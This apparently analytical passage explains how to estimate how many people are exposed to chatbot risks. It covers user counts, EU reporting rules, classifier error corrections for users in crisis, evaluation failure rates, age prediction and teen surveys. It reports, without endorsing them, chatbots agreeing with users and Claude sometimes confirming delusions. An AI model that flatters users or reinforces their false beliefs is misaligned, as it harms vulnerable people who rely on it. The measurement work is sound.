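Counting messages instead of conversations can also change the findings. Suppose nine people each exchange two messages about recipes, and a tenth exchanges 82 about a divorce. The divorce accounts for 10% of the conversations but 82% of the messages. For the paper, researchers picked conversations and then one message from each. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that its later data sample messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight, and that some of the reported shares differ as a result.

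The later data are called Signals, and OpenAI updates them regularly. The edition of 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026. It ranks countries by messages per person and breaks messages down by topic and by the sender's age, but it doesn't give the number of users in any of these groups. Estimating that number requires combining the shares with a headline total, which is easy to get wrong because a group's share of messages can differ from its share of users. For example, if users aged 18 to 24 send 30% of messages, but each sends twice as many as other users do, they are only about 18% of users.

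Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a system called Clio to study users' conversations with them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation without the private details, software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts can then see that many people are asking about visa applications, for example, without seeing who asked. Anthropic uses this method for its Economic Index, whose January 2026 edition draws on a million conversations with the Claude app and a million exchanges through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the app conversations and nearly half of the API exchanges, so a study of consumer accounts alone would have given a poor picture of business use.

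Microsoft has published two kinds of figures. *It's About Time* (2025), its report on the Copilot assistant, analyses 37.5 million conversations and finds that health is the leading topic on phones. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports come closer to a head count. They estimate that 16.3% of people worldwide used some company's generative AI in the second half of 2025. In principle this avoids double counting, because a person who uses three assistants counts once. But Microsoft mainly sees activity on its own systems, so the estimate depends heavily on its adjustments for phones, other computers and differences in internet access.

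| | Sample | Period | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.58 million messages | May 2024 to July 2025 | Business plans, under-18s, people not logged in |
| OpenAI Signals | 100,000 conversations a month (in the edition to December 2025) | July 2024 to September 2026 | Business plans, Codex, under-18s, people who opted out of training |
| Anthropic Economic Index | 1 million app conversations, 1 million API exchanges | One week in November 2025 | Business plans for the app |
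| Microsoft Copilot report | 37.5 million conversations | January to September 2025 | Business and education accounts |

The people and conversations left out are often the ones a risk assessor most wants to know about. For good privacy reasons, OpenAI also removes deleted conversations and those of banned accounts from Signals. But people may be more likely to delete a conversation about an abortion or a suicidal thought than one about a spreadsheet, so the share of sensitive conversations in the data is probably too low. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures and withholds results for small groups, so that nobody can identify individual users. These steps have little effect on a figure for all adults in Brazil, but they could hide a small group at high risk.

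Tests and use also differ in language. OpenAI says that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, so a failure rate measured only in English may be wrong for most of the people it is supposed to describe.

Researchers can also study use without the companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, collected complete chat histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, after a program on each person's device had removed names and contact details. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their chats. Both show what people ask, including in countries where companies publish little. But people who share their chats probably differ from those who don't, especially in what they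 are willing to discuss, and neither approach can measure the total number of users.

### The count that EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law on online services, requires online platforms and search engines, except those run by small companies, to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The law calls these users "active recipients", and they don't need an account to be counted. Companies should count each person once where they can and leave out bots, but they don't have to track people across devices to do it.

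If the average reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate the service as "very large". The company must then assess the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, had 11.2 million monthly users in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six to September 2025. The extra duties that come with passing 45 million users apply only once the Commission designates the service. In early 2026 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT search.

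These numbers are more clearly defined than the headline totals, but they cover less than they seem to. The law covers services that spread other people's content or search the web, and a chatbot that writes its own replies doesn't fit either description well. A person in Lyon who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter, without any web search, isn't counted. The 120.4 million is therefore a minimum for ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU. Because it is a six-month average, it also understates current use when the service is growing. If use rises steadily from 60 million to 180 million a month, the average is 120 million, even though the service now has 180 million users.

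The threshold also gives companies a reason to report fewer users. Zalando, an online fashion shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count them all because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own goods. The same dispute could easily arise over a chatbot that searches the web for only some questions.

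### Should companies have to publish more?

The main argument for wider disclosure, made by Mengesha and colleagues, is that outsiders can't interpret a rise in incidents without knowing how much use has grown. At present only the company knows this, and it has an interest in how the rise is explained.

OpenAI (2026) made part of this argument when it launched Signals. It warned that without consistent data, isolated anecdotes can drive public debate, and it called credible measurement part of "public infrastructure". OpenAI was writing about jobs and education, but the point applies just as well to safety.

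Companies also tend to disclose user numbers voluntarily when the news is good. Rijo's quarterly figures include a user total for the Gemini app for every quarter from late 2025 except the first quarter of 2026. 9to5Google notes that the app's early figures, 90 million in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025, became public through court documents. A researcher calculating incident rates over those two years would have had to rely on documents from a lawsuit.

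Privacy is a serious objection to companies releasing conversations, or breakdowns detailed enough to identify someone in a small town, but a weak objection to publishing a national total. It also matters somewhat when regulators ask for better counts, because companies must link a person's devices to remove duplicates and find out users' ages to count children. Collecting less of this information protects users' privacy but makes their exposure harder to estimate.

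Companies have substantial commercial reasons to keep user numbers secret. The ratio of weekly to monthly users shows how many people come back, which rivals and investors would like to know. A breakdown by country would show competitors where to advertise. Regulators could limit the commercial harm by accepting figures a few months late or receiving the most sensitive ones in confidence, although confidential figures wouldn't help outside researchers.

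Companies can also fairly say that user totals are misleading when each company defines a user differently. This is a reason for a common definition, which no company can create alone. The EU's rules show that a regulator can write one, even if companies then argue about borderline cases.

Researchers could estimate exposure from a few figures: the number of people who used each product in a week, a month and a year, the number of conversations they had, and a rough breakdown by age and country. OpenAI and Google almost certainly have most of these numbers already. If OpenAI published a monthly total, or Google a weekly one, researchers could at least compare the world's two largest chatbots over the same period.

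## Estimating how many users are in a crisis

A user total doesn't show how many of those people are suicidal or losing touch with reality when they open the app. OpenAI estimated this for ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that trained the chatbot to respond better to people in distress, and gives the share of users and messages with three kinds of warning sign:

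| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The head counts come from *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, which applied the percentages to ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. With OpenAI's current 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people, but only if the share hasn't changed in a year.

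The three groups add up to almost 3 million people, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the sum counts them more than once. If the groups overlap as much as possible, they contain an estimated 1.2 million distinct people.

News reports blurred the categories further. OpenAI's 0.15% refers to users with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* described them as 1.2 million users who talk to the chatbot about suicidal ideation, which is a wider group. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counted them separately.

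### Why the share of messages is lower

The weekly count includes any user who has at least one conversation with warning signs, even though most of that person's messages may be about other things. Suppose 100 people send 26 messages each in a week, and one of them writes five messages about suicide. The count would include 1% of the users, although only about 0.2% of the messages were about suicide.

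The two shares give a rough number of worrying messages per flagged user. ChatGPT users sent an average of 26 messages a week in July 2025, so the estimate for psychosis and mania is 26 × 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or about four a week. The same calculation gives about five for emotional attachment and nine for suicide. The nine is probably too high, because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users, one that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some of those messages must come from people outside the 0.15% of users who were flagged.

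An average also hides the heaviest users. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, said in court documents described by The Daily Aus that he spent almost four hours a day on ChatGPT in the period before his death.

### How classifier errors change the count

People can't read enough conversations to produce these numbers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Companies therefore use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, and every classifier makes mistakes.

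Three numbers describe those mistakes. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier leaves unflagged. A company can usually raise recall by flagging weaker signs, but this also produces more false alarms and lowers precision. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

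False alarms matter more when the condition is rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity, it finds 99 of the 100 sick people but also flags about 10,000 healthy ones, so about 99% of the people it flags are healthy.

The share that a classifier reports is therefore a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

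measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, uses it in its online calculators. It solves the equation for the true share. UC Davis' *True Prevalence from Apparent Prevalence*, a guide to interpreting surveys based on blood tests, gives the same formula:

true prevalence = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

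Here is how classifier errors would change OpenAI's 0.15% figure if the classifier finds 80% of real cases. The error rates are invented because OpenAI published none.

| Specificity | True share of users | People in crisis | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million | none | 100% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1.0 million | 0.4 million | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.5 million | 0.8 million | 33% |

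Lowering the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point cuts the estimate by two-thirds. At 99.85%, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.15%, so the corrected estimate would be zero. At an even lower specificity, the formula gives a negative number of people. Software from the Bristol Vaccine Centre replaces negative results with zero, but for a deployer they mainly suggest that the assumed specificity is too low or the sample too small.

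Missed cases and false alarms can also cancel out. In an example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, a condition affects 10% of people and a test has 80% sensitivity, so the measured share is correct if specificity is about 97.8%. If the condition affected 0.15% of people, specificity would have to be about 99.97%. A classifier with the same sensitivity but lower specificity would overstate the number of people in crisis, even though it misses a fifth of them.

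### How to measure the errors

It is hard to measure specificity directly with this much accuracy. Among 10,000 users who are not in crisis, a specificity of 99.95% produces about five false alarms and 99.9% produces about ten. Measuring precision is much easier. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users, they should find about 667 real cases in the first situation and 333 in the second. The deployer can then use a simpler version of the correction:

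people in crisis = people flagged × precision ÷ recall

With 1.2 million people flagged, a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, this again gives 1.0 million.

Recall takes the most work to estimate, because the missed cases are scattered among the users the classifier didn't flag. In the middle row of the table, the classifier misses 200,000 people, or about one in 4,000 unflagged users. Clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 of those users would find only two or three missed cases. A deployer can get a better estimate by taking extra samples from users who came close to being flagged, as long as it corrects for the extra sampling when it calculates the total.

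Outsiders can test recall by creating accounts and holding conversations that a system ought to flag. For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the American non-profit Common Sense Media had testers discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No conversation triggered an alert to the parent. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

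This result can't be used in the formula as the sensitivity of the classifier behind OpenAI's 2025 estimate. Parental alerts are a different system, and OpenAI may reasonably want stronger evidence before it contacts a parent than before it counts a user in a statistic. But the same method would work for the classifier if OpenAI let outsiders see which test accounts the classifier had flagged.

Classifiers also flag different things depending on their purpose. Anthropic uses one to decide when to show Claude users a banner with helplines, and it flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. This is sensible for a banner, since showing one unnecessarily does little harm. But an estimate of users in crisis based on these banners would include people who were only writing fiction.

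Other users are in crisis but never say so. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time would miss these users, even if it detected explicit statements well.

OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might "change materially" as its definitions and methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. For example, if 0.15% of users are in crisis and an improved classifier finds 80% of them instead of 60%, the measured share rises from 0.09% to 0.12%, leaving false alarms aside. The number of users in crisis would appear to have grown by a third when only the classifier had changed. To show how much of a rise comes from the classifier, a company can run the old and new versions on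 the same week of conversations and publish both results.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's percentages describe one week. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, the yearly total is also 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, it is about 60 million (52 × 1.2 million). The general formula, if the number of weekly users stays the same, is:

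people flagged in a year = 52 × people flagged in a week ÷ average number of weeks in which each person is flagged

If the average is four weeks, the total is about 16 million. Crises usually come and go, so the true total is probably far from both extremes. OpenAI hasn't published the average.

A company that wants to offer live counsellors needs to know how many users are in a crisis each week. The yearly number matters if a model that handles suicidal users badly stays in service all year.

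Classifier errors make yearly totals even less reliable. In the middle row of the table, the classifier correctly flags 800,000 people each week and raises 400,000 false alarms. If the real cases are the same people all year but the false alarms fall on different people each week, the company would flag almost 22 million people in a year, and fewer than 4% of them would be in crisis. False alarms probably aren't that random, because someone writing a novel about suicide could be flagged every week for months. Still, a company can't get a reliable yearly count just by counting the accounts it has flagged.

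The time window also matters when comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy. The 12.6% covers a whole year, one age group, and thoughts as well as plans, and it doesn't depend on whether people told a chatbot.

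### Does the chatbot cause the crisis?

OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in crisis. Platformer accepts this but asks to what extent chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions, since they tend to agree with their users. The percentages can't answer that question, so researchers would have to follow people over time or compare users with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

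An exposure estimate mostly doesn't need to establish what caused a user's crisis, because a dangerous reply puts a suicidal person at greater risk whatever the cause. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different, because nobody can develop it without using ChatGPT. If the attachment is already displacing some users' friendships or work, the 0.15% figure for attachment includes people who have already been harmed.

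### Being in crisis and getting a bad answer

The 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent are at raised risk, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily fail them. Many may have received a good reply, and some may have called a helpline because of it.

OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations for being difficult, so we can't multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that 108,000 people a week got a bad answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports similar tests, says that the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. OpenAI repeated this warning when it released GPT-5.1 the following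 month.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the estimate depends on the choice of test. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. In a third test, the model took over real conversations that older models had begun, sometimes badly, and responded appropriately in 91%. Multiplying each failure rate by the same 1.2 million people would give about 17,000, 168,000 and 108,000 inappropriate responses.

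Tests don't reliably predict the size of an improvement either. In OpenAI's test on psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The company estimated that the drop in real use was 65%.

That estimate also suggests that OpenAI has a figure for the failure rate in real conversations, since it could hardly have calculated a drop without one. But it published only the drop, and a 65% drop could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

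The missing figure is the chance that a person in crisis receives at least one bad reply during a week of ordinary use. This chance is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the chance that a reply is bad and k is the number of messages the person sends about the crisis that week.

With the rough figure of nine messages a week and some invented failure rates, the results for 1.2 million people are:

| Bad replies in real use | Chance per person per week | People who get a bad reply |
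|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 11,000 |
| 1% | 9% | 104,000 |
| 9% | 57% | 690,000 |

Even if 9% of replies in real use were bad, an estimate of 108,000 people would be far too low, because most people send more than one message. The formula assumes that bad replies occur independently. If they cluster in a few long conversations, fewer people receive them, but each receives more.

A company that published this rate would also need to define a bad reply. OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully match its guidelines as a failure, which could include both a reply that omits a helpline number and one that gives instructions for self-harm. The clinicians who helped assess the model agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. With that much disagreement, a measured failure rate of 1% or 2% depends heavily on whose judgement the company uses. The company could report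 the most dangerous failures separately, because experts are more likely to agree on those.

The estimate would also have to include people whom the classifier missed. If neither the classifier nor the chatbot recognises indirect signs of distress, the people left out of the count are also the most likely to get a bad reply, so a failure rate based only on flagged conversations would be too low.

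### What other figures exist

Anthropic has since published figures for Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a Claude model to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes acute crises and immediate threats to someone's safety. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about one in 1,200.

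Anthropic's one in 300 (0.33%) isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than users and used a broader category than suicidal planning. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, one in 300 is 5,000, which could come from 5,000 people or from 500 people who had ten each. The researchers analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell which.

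Anthropic also measured something closer to a failure in real use. It found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in about one conversation in 1,300. This rate comes from ordinary conversations instead of deliberately difficult tests, so it makes sense to multiply it by a number of Claude conversations. Anthropic stresses that it measured the potential for harm and could rarely see what people did afterwards. The rate is also an average over all users, and may well be higher for people who are already delusional.

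Applying these rates to other chatbots is riskier because people may use them differently. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, while most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with work. The Decoder, a technology news site, used the Claude rates to estimate that ChatGPT has 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable users. The real number could easily be higher, and it would still count conversations rather than users.

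Platformer welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and hoped for new data within six months to a year. In a May 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in difficult tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis.

The same update introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI could in principle use such notes to follow a crisis over several weeks and narrow the estimated range of 1.2 million to 60 million people a year. But it says it keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Storing them for a year to improve the estimate would mean keeping a long record of users' crises, so a study of volunteers might be a better way to find out how long these crises last.

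## Counting children and other vulnerable groups

People call a user vulnerable either because the user belongs to a group, such as children, older people or disabled people, or because the user is in a situation such as grief, debt, illness or waiting for a decision that will determine where they live. Group membership usually lasts for years and often appears in someone's records, while a situation can begin suddenly and end within a month.

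Counting vulnerable people by group leaves out a healthy 40-year-old whose wife has just died, because he belongs to none of the usual groups. But if he asks a chatbot whether there is any point in going on, a careless reply could harm him more than it would almost any other user. Safeguards can also miss people whose crisis is sudden. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for under-18s, it received parental alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A teenager whose crisis had begun that evening would probably not have triggered an alert.

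A 14-year-old using an app that only explains algebra belongs to a vulnerable group because she is a child, but she would probably lose a mark for a wrong answer, just as an adult in an evening class would. Counting her as a person at raised risk inflates the total.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes quizzes, a study mode and reminders not to take shortcuts with homework, but unlike a dedicated homework tool, ChatGPT is a general chatbot that teenagers can also use to talk about their lives. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT in a given week to study, look something up, practise a skill or get work done. These users can't all be counted as low risk, because a teenager who uses it for algebra may also ask it about fasting.

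The right definition depends on the hazard. For sexual role play, age itself matters, and OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in impulse control and risk perception. For advice about debt, a 50-year-old who is about to lose a house is more vulnerable than a 15-year-old with no bank account. A deployer can use both definitions, as long as it counts anyone who meets both, such as a grieving teenager, only once in the total.

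Counting people in vulnerable situations is sometimes no harder than counting members of vulnerable groups. If a city uses an AI tool to rank applications for emergency housing, it has a list of the applicants, all of whom depend on the decision. A chatbot company has no such list, so it has to infer from what people write whether they are grieving or in debt.

### Which roles experts consider most vulnerable

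*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* sorted people by role instead. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise.

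AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI who don't necessarily use it) received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers mostly received 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power or data mostly received 2. The researchers defined consensus as 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. This is a strong result because the rule is stricter for a median of 5, where only answers of 4 and 5 count, than for a median of 3, where answers of 2, 3 and 4 count.

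The study supports counting third parties as well as users, but a deployer can't use it to identify which users need the most protection, because a child, an airline pilot and a recent widower are all "AI users". The ratings also partly reflect how many people a risk could reach. One expert explained a high rating by writing that affected stakeholders "bear the impact at population scale". Multiplying such a rating by a head count would count population size twice.

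### Asking users their age

Children are the easiest vulnerable group to define, since a deployer needs only a date of birth. The simplest way to count them is to ask for one at sign-up and add up the accounts whose users are under 18. OpenAI places anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 in ChatGPT for Teens.

Counting accounts with a stated age under 18 probably underestimates the number of children, because a child who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to claim to be older, while few adults have a reason to claim to be 15. The count may also become less accurate as protections get stricter, since children then have more reason to lie. People who use a chatbot without an account state no age.

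According to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's system can treat an account as a minor's even if the user gave an adult's date of birth, so the company evidently doesn't rely on stated ages alone.

### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and their stated age. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics the person discusses. The prediction can change, so an account can move into the teen version after months in the adult one. An adult whose account is moved can switch it back by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document.

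Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate, but the Wall Street Journal reported one in March 2026, in an article about OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations. According to Keegan's summary of that article in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system classified minors as adults 12% of the time. This was the rate "at one point", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, so it may have improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. At a 12% error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

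The 100 million is itself uncertain. If it is the number of minors the system recognised, and the system missed 12% of all minors, the true number would be about 114 million.

Adults can also end up in the teen version, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports. Because ChatGPT has many more adult users than children, even a small error rate among adults greatly affects the count. Suppose 900 million people use ChatGPT in a week, 100 million of them are minors, and the system recognises 88% of the minors:

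| Adults classified as minors | Minors recognised | Adults added by mistake | Total classified as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million | 8 million | 96 million |
| 1.5% | 88 million | 12 million | 100 million |
| 5% | 88 million | 40 million | 128 million |

The total in the middle row is accurate only by chance, but a company that knows both error rates can correct its total with the same formula used for users in crisis.

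Appeals make the count harder to interpret because adults in the teen version have a reason to prove their age, while minors in the adult version do not. If every misclassified adult in the bottom row appealed, the total would fall from 128 million, which is too high, to 88 million, which is too low, even though the number of children hadn't changed.

OpenAI also applies the safer teen version when it isn't confident about someone's age. This is reasonable as protection, but it means that the number of accounts in the teen version isn't an estimate of the number of teens. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 accounts a 30% chance of belonging to a minor. OpenAI might put all 1,000 in the teen version, but if the probabilities are accurate on average, only about 300 belong to minors. A company can therefore keep the cautious rule for deciding who gets the teen version, and add up the probabilities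 to estimate how many users are minors.

### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teen use on 7 October 2026. Teens spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, Geo News reports, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teen took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but some of those conversations would have ended anyway. Comparing conversations that had a reminder with similar ones that didn't would show how much difference the reminders made.

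Geo News gives only averages and shares, not a count of teenage users. The 1.2 billion users in OpenAI's post of the same day, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, are people of all ages. If the earlier figure of 100 million minors still holds, 2% would be 2 million. It also matters whether the 2% are teens who did this on a given day or teens who have ever done it, because the second group could include many who did it once before an exam.

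The average could include a few very heavy users. If 2% of teens spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would contribute 3.6 minutes to the average across all teens. With an average of 15 minutes, they would account for almost a quarter of the time teens spend on the service.

OpenAI can presumably report only on the teens it recognises. Those it mistakes for adults may use ChatGPT differently, since their behaviour contributed to the error. They also don't get the protections of the teen version, so leaving them out probably makes the figures look better. For outsiders to estimate exposure, OpenAI would also need to publish the number of accounts it classifies as under 18 and the rates at which it mistakes teens for adults and adults for teens.

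Records of past harm can't show how many children a failure could reach. Even a study of 1,331 incidents involving children covers only the cases that someone reported.

### From a survey to a head count

Researchers can also ask teenagers directly. From 25 September to 9 October 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 who lived with their parents, along with one parent of each. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the teens said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their teen did, and another 28% weren't sure. A survey that asked only parents would have missed about a fifth of the teenage users.

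The basic calculation is:

number of users = population × share who use the product

The population would normally come from a census. With a round 21 million as the number of American teens in this age group, the results are:

| Teens who | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Use any chatbot | 64% | 13.4 million |
| Use ChatGPT | 59% | 12.4 million |
| Use a chatbot at least once a week | 46% | 9.7 million |
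| Use a chatbot daily | about 30% | 6.3 million |
| Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | 2.5 million |

The weekly row most closely matches the weekly user counts that companies publish, though it covers all chatbots together. Using the first row would overstate a week's exposure by almost 40%.

Multiplying by the wrong population is another easy mistake. Scientific American correctly reports that 59% of all the teens in the survey use ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* gives the 59% as a share of teens who use chatbots. Applying the percentage to that smaller group gives only 7.9 million teen ChatGPT users, which is 4.5 million too few.

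That mistake is more than six times as large as the survey's margin of error. The margin is 3.3 percentage points, or about 0.7 million teens, so the estimate for all chatbots runs from 12.7 to 14.1 million. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ n)

For a share of 50%, a simple random sample of 1,458 teens would have a margin of error of 2.6 points. Pew's margin is wider because it interviewed extra Black and Hispanic families and then weighted their answers down to match their share of the population. This left the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 teens.

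Without weighting, the extra interviews would distort the total. The population figures in this example are assumptions:

| Group | Interviews | Population | Have used chatbots for emotional support | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White teens | 536 | 10.5 million | 8% | 0.84 million |
| Hispanic teens | 492 | 5.5 million | 13% | 0.72 million |
| Black teens | 279 | 2.9 million | 21% | 0.61 million |

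The three groups add up to about 2.2 million people. Weighting each group by its number of interviews instead gives an average of 12.7%, or 2.4 million people, which is about 10% too high.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not errors caused by teens who hide what they do or parents who refuse to take part. Of the 2,067 eligible parents who responded, 449 didn't let Pew contact their teen. If 80% of those teens used chatbots, the overall share would be about 68% instead of 64%, and if only half did, it would be about 61%. Either change is roughly as large as the margin of error. The survey also leaves out children under 13 and teens who don't live with their parents, some of whom may be especially vulnerable.

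Surveys have an advantage over age prediction because a teen who lied to OpenAI about their age has no obvious reason to lie to Pew. The two methods would be most useful together. If OpenAI published its count of American minors, a large gap between that count and a survey estimate would suggest that at least one was wrong.

### Groups too small for a survey

A national survey works poorly for small groups. Pew had too few Asian teens to report them separately, and its margin of error for the 279 Black teens was 7.8 points. Rarer groups would be much harder to measure. If 1% of teens, or 210,000 people, had a particular disability, a survey of 1,458 teens would include about 15 of them. If nine of those 15 used chatbots, the estimate would be 126,000 users with a margin of at least 25 points, so the true number could be anywhere from about 74,000 to 178,000.

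Mistakes also matter more in a small group. If 1% of the other teens ticked the wrong box, they would add about 14 people to the 15 who have the disability, so almost half of the apparent group wouldn't belong to it.

Researchers can pool several surveys that ask the same question. Five surveys would include about 75 disabled teens and reduce the margin of error to about 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Pooling suits stable behaviour better than chatbot use, because an average over five yearly surveys would be a poor estimate of current use.

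A targeted sample avoids this delay. Researchers could recruit 400 disabled teens through schools and clinics, which would give a margin of about 5 points. The sample would leave out teens who have no contact with those services, and the researchers would still need to know how many disabled teens there are in the country to calculate a head count. Targeting also costs more. Pew offered Black panel members $40 instead of the usual $10 and sent Hispanic families an extra reminder.

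Surveys are even less suitable for measuring acute crises. Pew's finding that 64% of teens use chatbots implies about 930 users in its sample. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for all ChatGPT users, the sample would contain one or two such teens.

### Whether counting is worth the loss of privacy

Counting vulnerable people requires collecting or inferring sensitive information about them. This can also affect people outside the group, as with OpenAI's age prediction, which has to examine adults' accounts to find the children's.

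Correcting a wrong prediction can require more personal data. TechRadar reports that adults placed in the teen version worry that proving their age will invade their privacy. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticises OpenAI for calling the process "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona, the outside company that handles verification, deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users can object by email. Verifying also exempts an account from further predictions, so a person who doesn't want OpenAI to infer their age from their behaviour may have to show their face to Persona.

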